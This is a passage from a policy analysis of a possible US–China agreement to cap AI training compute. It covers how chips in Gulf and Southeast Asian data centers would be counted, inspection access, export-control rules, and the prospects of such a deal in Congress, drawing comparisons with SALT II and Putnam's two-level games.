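Negotiators would need to lower training thresholds as algorithms improved, but a US–China commission could not bind American companies just by announcing a new threshold. In 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the members of the Montreal Protocol were not American law. The court feared that treating them as law would mean Congress had handed lawmaking power to an international body. Congress could instead set a range in advance, let an American agency adopt new thresholds within it, and vote on any threshold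 outside it.

**Enforcement.** Fines alone would not deter a rich company. Ordinary penalties under the Kill Switch Act would be up to $2 million a day, or $200 million for a 100-day run. Renting the 290,000 H100s needed to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in that time would cost about $1.7 billion at $2.50 per chip-hour, so the fine would add only 12 percent. Officials would need the power to switch off the chips. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that the kill-switch proposals leave unclear who would use such a power and when. A cap would make it easier to decide when, because exceeding a fixed number is easier to prove than an imminent catastrophe.

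China's confidence in an American promise would depend on the exit clause. Congress would want the American limits to end if China cheated. If the president alone could declare a breach, a later president could free American companies as easily as Trump restored sanctions on Iran. If the president needed the inspectors' agreement, American companies might stay under the cap while China blocked an investigation. Congress could let the president suspend the limits for 60 days and require a vote to end them permanently. That would give China time to answer the accusation and prevent a president who merely disliked the deal from ending it alone.

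## Whose cap would American data centers in the Gulf count against?

American data centers in the Gulf could count against the American cap, against no cap, or partly against China's, depending on whether negotiators count chips by location, owner, operator or user. If the American cap covered only chips on American soil, companies could easily escape it by building in Abu Dhabi and using the chips from California. Chinese companies already do much the same with chips they rent in Southeast Asia. Washington began restricting those rentals based on who uses the chips in November 2026, so it will find it harder to argue that American companies' chips in the Gulf shouldn't count.

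### What American companies are building abroad

The largest planned site is a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi. It includes Stargate UAE, a 1-gigawatt cluster that the Emirati technology group G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle expect to run. If a Blackwell chip and its supporting equipment draw 2.5 kilowatts, 1 gigawatt can power 400,000 chips. If each chip is equivalent to 2.5 H100s, that is about 1 million H100-equivalents. The full campus would have 5 million, half the American stock in the earlier example.

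Most of the campus is still a plan. An executive at Khazna Data Centers, the Emirati company building it, said in August that the first 200 megawatts were on track for 2026. Khazna had enclosed two 100-megawatt buildings and was installing equipment inside, according to *Abu Dhabi's 5GW UAE-US AI Campus stays on track despite regional conflict* (Khaleej Times, 2026). In late October it was still unclear how far the work had come, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026).

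During the Iran war, drones damaged two Amazon Web Services data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and disrupted their power. Khazna says that its own data centers kept running and that the war did not delay the campus. But six people told Reuters in September that the UAE was quietly revising the 5-gigawatt plan because of the war (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026). Zanon describes a plan to split the campus into smaller sites. Khazna and Reuters' sources could both be right, because Khazna had bought the equipment for the first buildings before the fighting began, and the UAE can still move the rest of the campus.

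Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, said in 2025 that it wanted 1.9 gigawatts of data centers by 2030, and it announced a 500-megawatt site with Elon Musk's xAI. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved far fewer chips than these plans would need, letting Humain and G42 each buy up to 35,000 GB300 chips, or nearly 90,000 H100-equivalents. Outside the Gulf, Google plans a gigawatt-scale site in the Indian port of Visakhapatnam, and Oracle is investing heavily in Malaysia.

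### Four ways to count one site

Suppose a 1-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi has 1 million H100-equivalents. An Emirati company owns it and an American company runs it. American AI developers rent 600,000 of these, Emirati customers rent 300,000, and a Chinese company rents 100,000 under an American license. The United States has 10 million H100-equivalents at home and China has 2 million, and neither has other compute abroad.

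| Millions of H100-equivalents, counted by | United States | China | Under neither cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territory | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Owner's headquarters | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator's headquarters | 11 | 2 | 0 |
| User | 10.6 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Whichever cap the two countries chose, Washington would prefer to count data centers by territory or owner. Under a freeze, either method would leave American companies free to expand in Abu Dhabi. Under a fixed ratio, every chip counted as American would raise China's ceiling, so Beijing would want to count by operator.

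Ownership is the easiest of the four to manipulate. An American company near its limit could sell a data center in Texas to a Gulf investment fund and rent it back. The American total would fall even though the company still used the same chips in the same building. Gulf funds already finance AI infrastructure in the United States, according to UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026), so buyers would not be hard to find.

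Companies can also move their headquarters. In July 2026 the Commerce Department let eight American companies, including OpenAI, Oracle and Microsoft, receive advanced chips in the UAE without a license. It gave G42 and its subsidiary Core42 the same access until April 6, 2027. To keep that access, they must "become U.S. companies" or apply again, according to the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). If the Emirati owner in the example became American, the US total under the ownership rule would rise to 11 million even if no new chips were installed.

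Counting by operator is harder to evade, because somebody has to run the machines every day. American officials have used this test too. Commerce Secretary Lutnick told lawmakers in 2025 that allies could buy AI chips "provided they're run by an approved American data centre operator", according to the Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. But an operator may have no say over what its customers train. In the example, the operator rule would count the Chinese company's 100,000 H100-equivalents against the American cap.

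Counting chips by user fits the purpose of the caps best, since a country gains from the chips its companies can use. But the totals would change whenever a contract ended, and idle chips would count against no country's cap. Negotiators would also have to define a user. If a Brazilian student asks an American chatbot a question, the American company should count as the user, because it decides what the chips run.

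### How a territorial cap would push building abroad

The freeze at 10 million H100-equivalents would stop American companies from adding another 10 million at home. If it applied only to American territory, they could add them abroad, but they would need about 10 gigawatts, twice the power of the planned campus in Abu Dhabi. Zanon writes that the campus alone could use as much electricity as a quarter of the UAE's current demand. The companies would therefore need several host countries and several years to build this capacity.

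An equal cap would give American companies more reason to move chips abroad. If they had to remove 5 million H100-equivalents from the United States, they could keep using some of them in foreign data centers. A cluster's distance from the United States matters little for training as long as its chips are close to one another. Companies already have a reason to build abroad, because allies such as Canada, Australia and Norway have large amounts of power, which the United States may struggle to add quickly.

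Chinese companies could not move abroad as easily. American controls would still restrict their access to Nvidia chips in third countries, and they would struggle to use Huawei's chips instead, because Huawei can't make enough for customers at home. In May 2025 the Commerce Department also warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips risked breaking American export rules, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. If a territorial cap set the same limit for both countries, American companies could therefore avoid it more easily than Chinese companies by building abroad.

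The Biden administration tried to control this kind of movement in its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule divided the world into close allies, countries under arms embargoes such as China, and a large middle group that included the UAE. American cloud companies with trusted status could build large data centers in the middle group, but they had to keep most of their AI computing power in the United States. They could put no more than 25 percent of it in the middle group and no more than 7 percent in any one of those countries, according to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025).

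Officials would have applied these shares to each company's chips worldwide, and so counted them by headquarters. A company with 2 million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 140,000 in the UAE. To run the whole Abu Dhabi site in the example, one company would have needed at least

1 million ÷ 0.07 ≈ 14.3 million H100-equivalents

worldwide, more than the entire American stock in the example.

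The rule limited where companies could build but not how much compute American companies could have in total. Combined with a territorial cap, however, its requirement to keep most chips in the United States would limit how much compute companies could add abroad to avoid the cap. A company frozen at 1 million H100-equivalents in the United States could have just under 1 million abroad, so its total could nearly double but grow no further.

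The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026. The Carnegie Endowment had recommended leaving the 7 percent limit out of any replacement, arguing that the 25 percent limit and the security requirements already protected American interests. Dropping the limit makes sense for chip security, but it would let a company concentrate a quarter of its computing power in one country where Chinese inspectors might have no access.

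### What happened to ship and aircraft fuel

Climate negotiators faced a similar problem with fuel for international flights and shipping. A Greek company may own a ship that sails under Panama's flag, buys fuel in Singapore and carries Chinese goods to Germany. In 1996 negotiators considered assigning such a ship's emissions to the country where the fuel was sold, the country of the ship's owner or operator, or the country of the cargo's owner, among other options. These options closely match the four ways of counting chips.

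Governments could not agree on whose totals should include emissions from fuel used in international aviation and shipping, so they report these emissions but leave them out of their national totals. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 excluded them from its binding targets for developed countries and told those countries to work through the UN's aviation and shipping agencies to limit them. The aviation agency took until 2016 to adopt a worldwide scheme, which relies largely on airlines paying for emission cuts elsewhere. Emissions from international transport roughly doubled between 1990 and 2019.

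Airlines and shipping companies fell outside the targets without changing their routes, but a territorial cap would give AI companies a reason to move compute abroad to escape it. If negotiators postponed the question of offshore compute (data centers abroad that a country's companies own, operate or rent), they could expect a growing share of new chips to go to those data centers.

### Getting inspectors into Abu Dhabi

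Counting chips by headquarters or operator would close the territorial loophole only if inspectors could check the foreign sites. Congress can regulate American companies abroad, so it could make OpenAI or Oracle declare its chips in Abu Dhabi, but it can't give Chinese inspectors the right to enter the UAE.

The INF Treaty's negotiators had to solve this problem too, because the American missiles were based in Western Europe. In December 1987, Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany signed an agreement with the United States that let Soviet inspectors onto their territory. Those governments had a strong reason to agree, since the treaty would remove Soviet missiles aimed at them.

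The UAE would have much less to gain. It wants the campus to grow, and a cap on American operators would limit that growth under an agreement the UAE had not helped to write. After the drone attacks, it may also be unwilling to show foreigners the layout and power supply of its data centers. Splitting the campus into smaller sites to make it harder to attack would also complicate inspections.

Washington could pressure the UAE through the chip supply. The Commerce Department lists the companies that may receive advanced chips there without a license, and it could make inspector access a condition of staying on the list. In return, the UAE might ask for its own allowance or for the right to run more of the chips itself.

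Chips that an Emirati company owned, ran and used itself would count toward neither country's total. The July rule also gives Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, license-free access to advanced chips. If those chips stood beside an American company's, inspectors would have to prove whose were whose, and the UAE would probably not let them near the military's. Beijing would worry that the UAE might secretly lend computing power to an American company, just as Washington would worry that Malaysia might do so for a Chinese one.

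### Chinese companies in Southeast Asia

Now suppose that a site in Malaysia also has 1 million H100-equivalents. A Singaporean company owns and runs it, and rents all of it to Chinese AI developers. China's total would rise to 3 million if negotiators counted by user, but would not change if they counted by territory, owner or operator.

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as companies built data centers there to serve Chinese customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company with data centers in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting chips to China, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026).

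Washington used to control advanced AI chips mainly by where they were going and where the recipient or its parent company was headquartered. A Chinese company's subsidiary needs a license to receive them wherever it operates, as *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains. But a Chinese company could rent time on chips that someone else had lawfully bought. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule on November 16, 2026, to try to stop this, and it took effect three days later.

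| | Remote access | Shipments to risky destinations |
|---|---|---|
| Where it applies | Every country except the United States | Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil |
| What requires a license | Supplying a data center that gives Chinese companies more than the threshold | Supplying advanced AI chips at all |
| Are American companies exempt? | No | Yes, if their suppliers file monthly reports |

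The bureau set the remote-access threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance". For an H100, officials multiply its peak speed of 989.5 trillion operations a second by the 16 bits in each number, which gives 15,832. The threshold is therefore

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s,

or about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. In 100 days, that many H100s could complete a training run of about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would thus cover clusters far too small to train a leading model.

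A data center cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a Chinese customer's work over several connected sites, because the bureau counts them together. An exporter must also find out who owns the data center's customers. If the data center refuses to say, officials will presume the exporter knew about the Chinese use, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The bureau's restrictions also cover a foreign company that rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese company. Data centers that already served Chinese companies above the threshold have until mid-February 2027 to get a license.

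These checks would help inspectors count by user, but the rule leaves gaps that a cap would have to close. Ten unconnected data centers could each rent 700 H100s to Chinese companies without a license, as long as Chinese companies were not the main users of any of them. The rule also doesn't apply to chips that Chinese companies rent inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only to recommend products or content, such as the next video on a social media app. Under a treaty, inspectors would have to add up the small rentals and confirm that the exempt chips were not training other models, which today's instruments cannot reliably do.

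The American exemption is narrower than early reports suggested. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that an American company can receive chips in Malaysia without a license but still needs permission to rent out computing power above the threshold to Chinese customers. The firm considers it unclear whether the bureau has legal authority for every part of the rule. The bureau used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its export rules, and it had supported a bill to extend its authority. The House passed that bill in January 2026, but it hasn't become law. If a court struck down the remote-access rule, Washington would lose its main way to make foreign data centers report their Chinese customers.

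Beijing objected that Washington had no right to decide whom other countries' companies could serve. Voice of America reported that Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security and interfering in China's cooperation with other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rule went against understandings between the two leaders. Xi was milder when he met Trump on November 19. According to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, he said the two countries should manage the differences they could not yet resolve and prevent escalation.

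### One rule for both countries

Whether chips are counted by location or by user could matter as much to Beijing as the size of its cap. ChinaTalk estimated in April that China had 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including about 1 million rented abroad. Under a cap of 3 million, China would have room for about 1.2 million more if chips were counted by location, but only 200,000 if they were counted by user.

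Each government therefore has a reason to want a territorial count for its own companies and a stricter count for the other's. Washington will find that position hard to defend after November. If 330 chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia are a security concern because of who uses them, Beijing can say the same of 400,000 chips that OpenAI uses in Abu Dhabi.

Negotiators could combine the rules. Each country's total would include every chip on its territory and every chip abroad that its companies operate or rent, minus any that the other country's companies rent. In the Abu Dhabi example, the American total would be 10.9 million and China's 2.1 million. The chips that Emirati customers rent would count as American, so an American operator could not keep capacity out of the total by renting it to a friendly local customer. All the chips at the Malaysian site would count as Chinese.

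The two countries would still depend on the UAE and Malaysia to admit inspectors. If a host refused, the agreement could count a site at its full power capacity against the country whose companies used it. A 1-gigawatt site would then add 1 million H100-equivalents to that country's total even if half its racks were empty. This would give the companies using the site a reason to press the host to let inspectors in.

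## Which deal could get through Congress?

Congress would probably reject either deal today. It is close to banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, and a president could then offer those chips to Beijing only if lawmakers approved. Mutual caps would probably need that approval too, plus a law limiting American companies' compute. But they might win over lawmakers who worry more about AI than about China.

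### Two audiences at once

When leaders negotiate abroad, they also bargain at home with the lawmakers, companies and voters whose approval they need. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). He used "win-set" to mean all the agreements a home audience would approve. Two governments can reach a lasting agreement only if their win-sets overlap.

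Strict demands at home can strengthen a negotiator's position or make a deal impossible. Suppose the only open question is the ceiling on China's compute. Congress would accept at most 3 million H100-equivalents, and Chinese leaders would accept no less than 2.5 million, so the negotiators could settle on any ceiling in that range. If Congress would accept at most 2.6 million, the American negotiator would get a lower ceiling, because he could truthfully say that Congress would reject anything higher. If Congress would accept at most 2.4 million, no deal would be possible.

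Putnam's opening example was the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. West Germany promised to stimulate its economy, and the United States promised to let its oil prices rise to the world level. Each government did something the other wanted, but each also had influential officials who already favored the policy for domestic reasons, and the summit helped them prevail at home.

*Beyond two-level games* (Knopf 1993), a study of the INF talks, argues that the two-level model does not sufficiently distinguish the ways domestic and foreign politics interact. In the chip dispute, for example, the Dutch government has objected, on behalf of the chipmaking equipment company ASML, to a bill in Congress.

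### The votes after the midterms

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026. They gained nine Senate seats, according to The New Indian Express's *Democrats flipped nine US Senate seats* (2026). From January they will hold 56 Senate seats to the Republicans' 44. They will also hold at least 259 of the 435 House seats, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026).

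| Step, if every member votes | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats agree |
|---|---|---|
| Approve a treaty | 67 senators | 11 senators |
| Pass a law that Trump signs | 60 senators to end debate, 218 House members | 4 senators |
| Pass a law over Trump's veto | 67 senators, 290 House members | 11 senators and up to 31 House members |

Democrats will also decide which bills reach a vote, and they have little reason to help Trump. In an AP poll of voters, 70 percent wanted Congress to check his administration (Scripps News, *Democrats win control of U.S. Senate, reclaiming majority from Republicans*, 2026). Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the midterms had made it harder for Trump to deliver what he promised Xi.

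### Congress and chip sales

Most Republicans and Democrats who have voted on chip sales to China want to restrict them. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act 42 to 2. The Senate version has three sponsors from each party, according to Senator Jim Banks's office (*Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act*, 2026).

In the fictional scenario *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026), a scandal at Nvidia then increases the pressure. In November its chief executive, Jensen Huang, admits to an affair with a former executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China. American officials suspect that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which Beijing denies. Huang resigns, but the board reinstates him 11 days later after Trump lobbies the directors. On December 3, senators from both parties question him sharply. He tells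 them he believes smugglers are getting Nvidia's chips into China but says the company has complied with export controls.

That day the last committee chairman whose consent was needed agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defense bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for half a century.

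| Bill | Main effect | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and restricts remote access | Cleared for the defense bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory tracking for advanced chips sent abroad | Cleared for the defense bill |
| MATCH Act | Restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, including by allies' companies | Cleared for the defense bill |
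| Remote Access Security Act | Extends export controls to chips that Chinese companies rent abroad | Passed the House in January, not the Senate |

Trump could veto the defense bill, but he wants the military spending in it. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution therefore expects him to sign almost anything it contains, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group The Alliance for Secure AI, gave at least a couple of the measures up to a 65 percent chance of passing.

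Reports differ on how long the Blackwell ban would last. The version the House committee approved in January would have lasted at least two years, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent, while Eastland gives a minimum of 18 months. An 18-month ban that began in December 2026 would end in mid-2028, before the earliest date Trump has suggested for selling Blackwells to China. If the ban were permanent, no president could include those chips in a deal until Congress changed the law.

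### Who would need the votes?

The ban would shift the burden of winning votes from opponents of chip sales to Trump. Without it, he can license Blackwells on his own authority, and Congress can stop him only by passing a law. He could veto that law, and 34 senators could uphold the veto. Under the ban, he would need a new law to allow the sales, which usually requires 60 senators and a majority of the House.

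H200s would be easier to include in a deal. The January text, which Khawam explains in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (2026), required the Commerce Department to notify two committees at least 30 days before it licensed such chips for China. Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale, but the president could veto it. The drafters copied this procedure from the law on foreign arms sales. Under that law, members of Congress have introduced about 300 such resolutions and have never blocked a sale with one.

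Committee leaders have more influence over arms sales than that record suggests. The State Department first tells them privately about a planned sale, and the sale generally doesn't go ahead while one of them objects. If the Commerce Department did the same for chips, Senator Elizabeth Warren could delay a deal. She is the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee and will probably chair it from January. In September she said Congress should set AI export policy through legislation rather than leave it to talks between the administration and China, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

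The ban could still help American negotiators, as in Putnam's model. Trump could tell Xi that Congress would release Blackwells only in return for verified limits. But this would work only if Xi believed that Congress would release them at all.

That is doubtful, because some opponents object to any trade. At the time of Xi's visit in September, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer accused Trump of having "negotiated away our export controls". FDD warned in December 2025 that the H200 sales set a harmful precedent for later negotiations. But both criticized sales that came with no limits on Chinese compute. A verified cap might win over a few lawmakers who see chips as leverage, though no vote or poll shows how many.

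The MATCH Act could also make a deal less attractive to Beijing. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit told CNA that China would probably treat new limits on chipmaking equipment as a "pretty big red line" and retaliate. Beijing might then ask for access to the equipment as part of any chip relief, and Congress would have to vote on that too.

### The Jackson amendment and SALT II

Congress has insisted on its own terms for arms control before. In May 1972, President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the SALT I interim agreement, which froze long-range missile launchers for five years. It allowed the United States 1,710 launchers and the Soviet Union 2,358. American officials accepted the lower number because the United States had more bombers and more warheads per missile, and the agreement limited neither.

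Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington State, feared the unequal numbers would become permanent. He wrote an amendment asking the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit American intercontinental forces to levels "inferior to" those of the Soviet Union. The Senate adopted it 56 to 35 that September, then approved the agreement 88 to 2. The amendment did not bind the president, but later negotiators knew they would need the votes of senators who had supported it.

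In 1974, President Ford and Brezhnev agreed to limit each country to 2,400 missile launchers and bombers combined. SALT II, which President Carter signed in June 1979, kept the limits equal and would have lowered them to 2,250. The Soviet Union had about 2,500 and would have had to remove some 250, while the United States would have had to remove about 30.

Jackson argued that despite the equal totals, the treaty left the Soviet Union with an advantage, because it could keep 308 very large missiles of a kind the United States did not have. Carter's party held 58 Senate seats, but he needed 67 votes and was not sure of getting them. In December 1979, ten members of the Senate Armed Services Committee endorsed a report against the treaty, while the other seven abstained. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan days later. Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to postpone the debate, and it never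 voted on the treaty. Both governments broadly kept to the limits until Reagan abandoned them in 1986.

Putnam called it "involuntary defection" when a leader can't carry out a deal because his home audience rejects it. Chinese negotiators would have to consider that risk in any agreement that needed Congress's approval. They could reduce it by asking Washington to pass the necessary law before China shut down any chips or admitted any inspectors.

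### What would Jackson's demand mean for compute?

Jackson demanded equality when the United States had fewer missile launchers than the Soviet Union. The United States has far more compute than China, so the same demand would protect much less of what Congress wants to keep. All the caps compared earlier meet that demand, even the equal ceiling, which would end the American lead.

A Congress that wanted to stay ahead would therefore ask for more than Jackson did. It might require a minimum ratio, such as the 10 to 1 that Representative Moolenaar has proposed for chip sales. Chinese negotiators could then quote Jackson in reply, because Congress would be demanding that China accept the kind of inferior limit that the Senate had asked the United States never to accept again.

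SALT II also suggests that opponents would look beyond the totals. An agreement that set limits in H100-equivalents would leave out differences in memory, just as the equal totals of 1979 left out missile size. A senator who disliked the agreement could point to any kind of chip that the unit undercounted and say China was getting more than its share.

### Would Congress limit American companies?

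More than half of voters said in NBC's exit poll that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. This doesn't show that they want a compute cap, since a voter may object to a nearby data center's electricity use and have no opinion about training runs. Gallup asked more directly about AI in a 2025 survey, and 80 percent of American adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But Gallup did not ask whether respondents would accept limits negotiated with China.

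A few politicians would go much further. In December 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders called for a national moratorium on new data centers, which would nearly freeze American compute. His proposal would restrict only the United States, so a mutual freeze should be easier for his supporters to defend.

Congress as a whole has moved in the opposite direction. On December 3, 2026, Trump signed a law that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects. The White House said the law would allow more data centers, and its sponsors included Democratic senators Martin Heinrich and Sheldon Whitehouse, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Signs Bill To Speed Up Permitting For Energy Projects* (2026). The law addresses the complaint about power bills by requiring new data centers to pay for the extra electricity they need or build their own supply.

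The AI safety measures now before Congress mostly concern how companies test and supervise their models. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require more reports of safety incidents and audits of AI systems that help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to reduce AI's dangers without giving up American leadership. An equal ceiling would conflict with preserving that leadership, but a freeze that kept the United States ahead might not.

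Trump, who opposes international regulation of AI, would be a bigger obstacle to mutual caps than Congress. His advisers have disagreed over chip controls, with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Trade Representative Greer siding with Bessent against Lutnick, according to the Los Angeles Times. But none of the four has publicly supported a cap on American companies.

Most of the industry would fight a cap on U.S. compute. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI, asked congressional leaders to drop the chip-tracking bill. It wrote that even the "impression of deepening U.S. government control" over American technology was harmful. Companies that oppose tracking exported chips would object far more to a limit on how many they may use at home.

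Nvidia would have particular reason to oppose mutual caps, because a freeze would cut its sales to American companies. H200 sales in China made up less than 1 percent of its data center revenue in the second quarter of 2026, so its Chinese sales would have to grow a great deal under chip relief to make up for the loss. Under a one-sided deal, Nvidia could gain the Chinese sales without losing any at home.

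Lobbying has limits, though. In 2025, Nvidia and the White House persuaded lawmakers to drop a bill that would have given American customers first claim on advanced chips. A year later, similar efforts have not kept the three new bills out of the defense package. Nvidia's industry group had said chip tracking might not be feasible, but on November 30 the company said it would require some overseas customers to use its location-tracking software.

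Anthropic has not joined the lobbying against the bills. Its chief executive wants a worldwide slowdown without chip relief for China, and has compared selling chips there to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea".

### Comparing the two deals' chances

A one-sided deal limited to H200s has the best chance of surviving Congress. Trump could approve the sales himself, and if Congress passed a bill to block them, he would need only 34 senators to sustain his veto. The new Senate has 44 Republicans, so he could lose ten of them and still have enough votes. But China would probably refuse the deal, because Beijing has shown little interest in H200s even without a cap.

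If the defense bill becomes law, a one-sided deal that included Blackwell chips would need 60 senators while the ban lasted. Lawmakers want a verified limit on Chinese compute, but to get it they would have to vote openly to let China buy better chips soon after voting to ban them. The vote would probably fail, especially while committees are investigating Nvidia.

Mutual caps in exchange for Blackwells are less likely to pass in the short term than a one-sided deal, because lawmakers would have to restrict companies in their own states as well as approve the chip sales. Their one political advantage is the kind of domestic support that made the Bonn bargain possible. Some Americans already want to slow AI at home, and an agreement with China would answer the objection that slowing down would let China overtake the United States. A one-sided deal would limit China without adding the limits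 at home that these people want.

Congress has never voted on a compute cap, so these conclusions are inferences from votes on chip exports, general polls about AI and companies' behavior. Opinion could shift quickly after a serious AI accident, as it turned against SALT II after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Even then, Congress could limit American companies by law but could not negotiate with Xi. Unless Trump changes his mind, mutual caps will have to wait for the president who takes office in January 2029.
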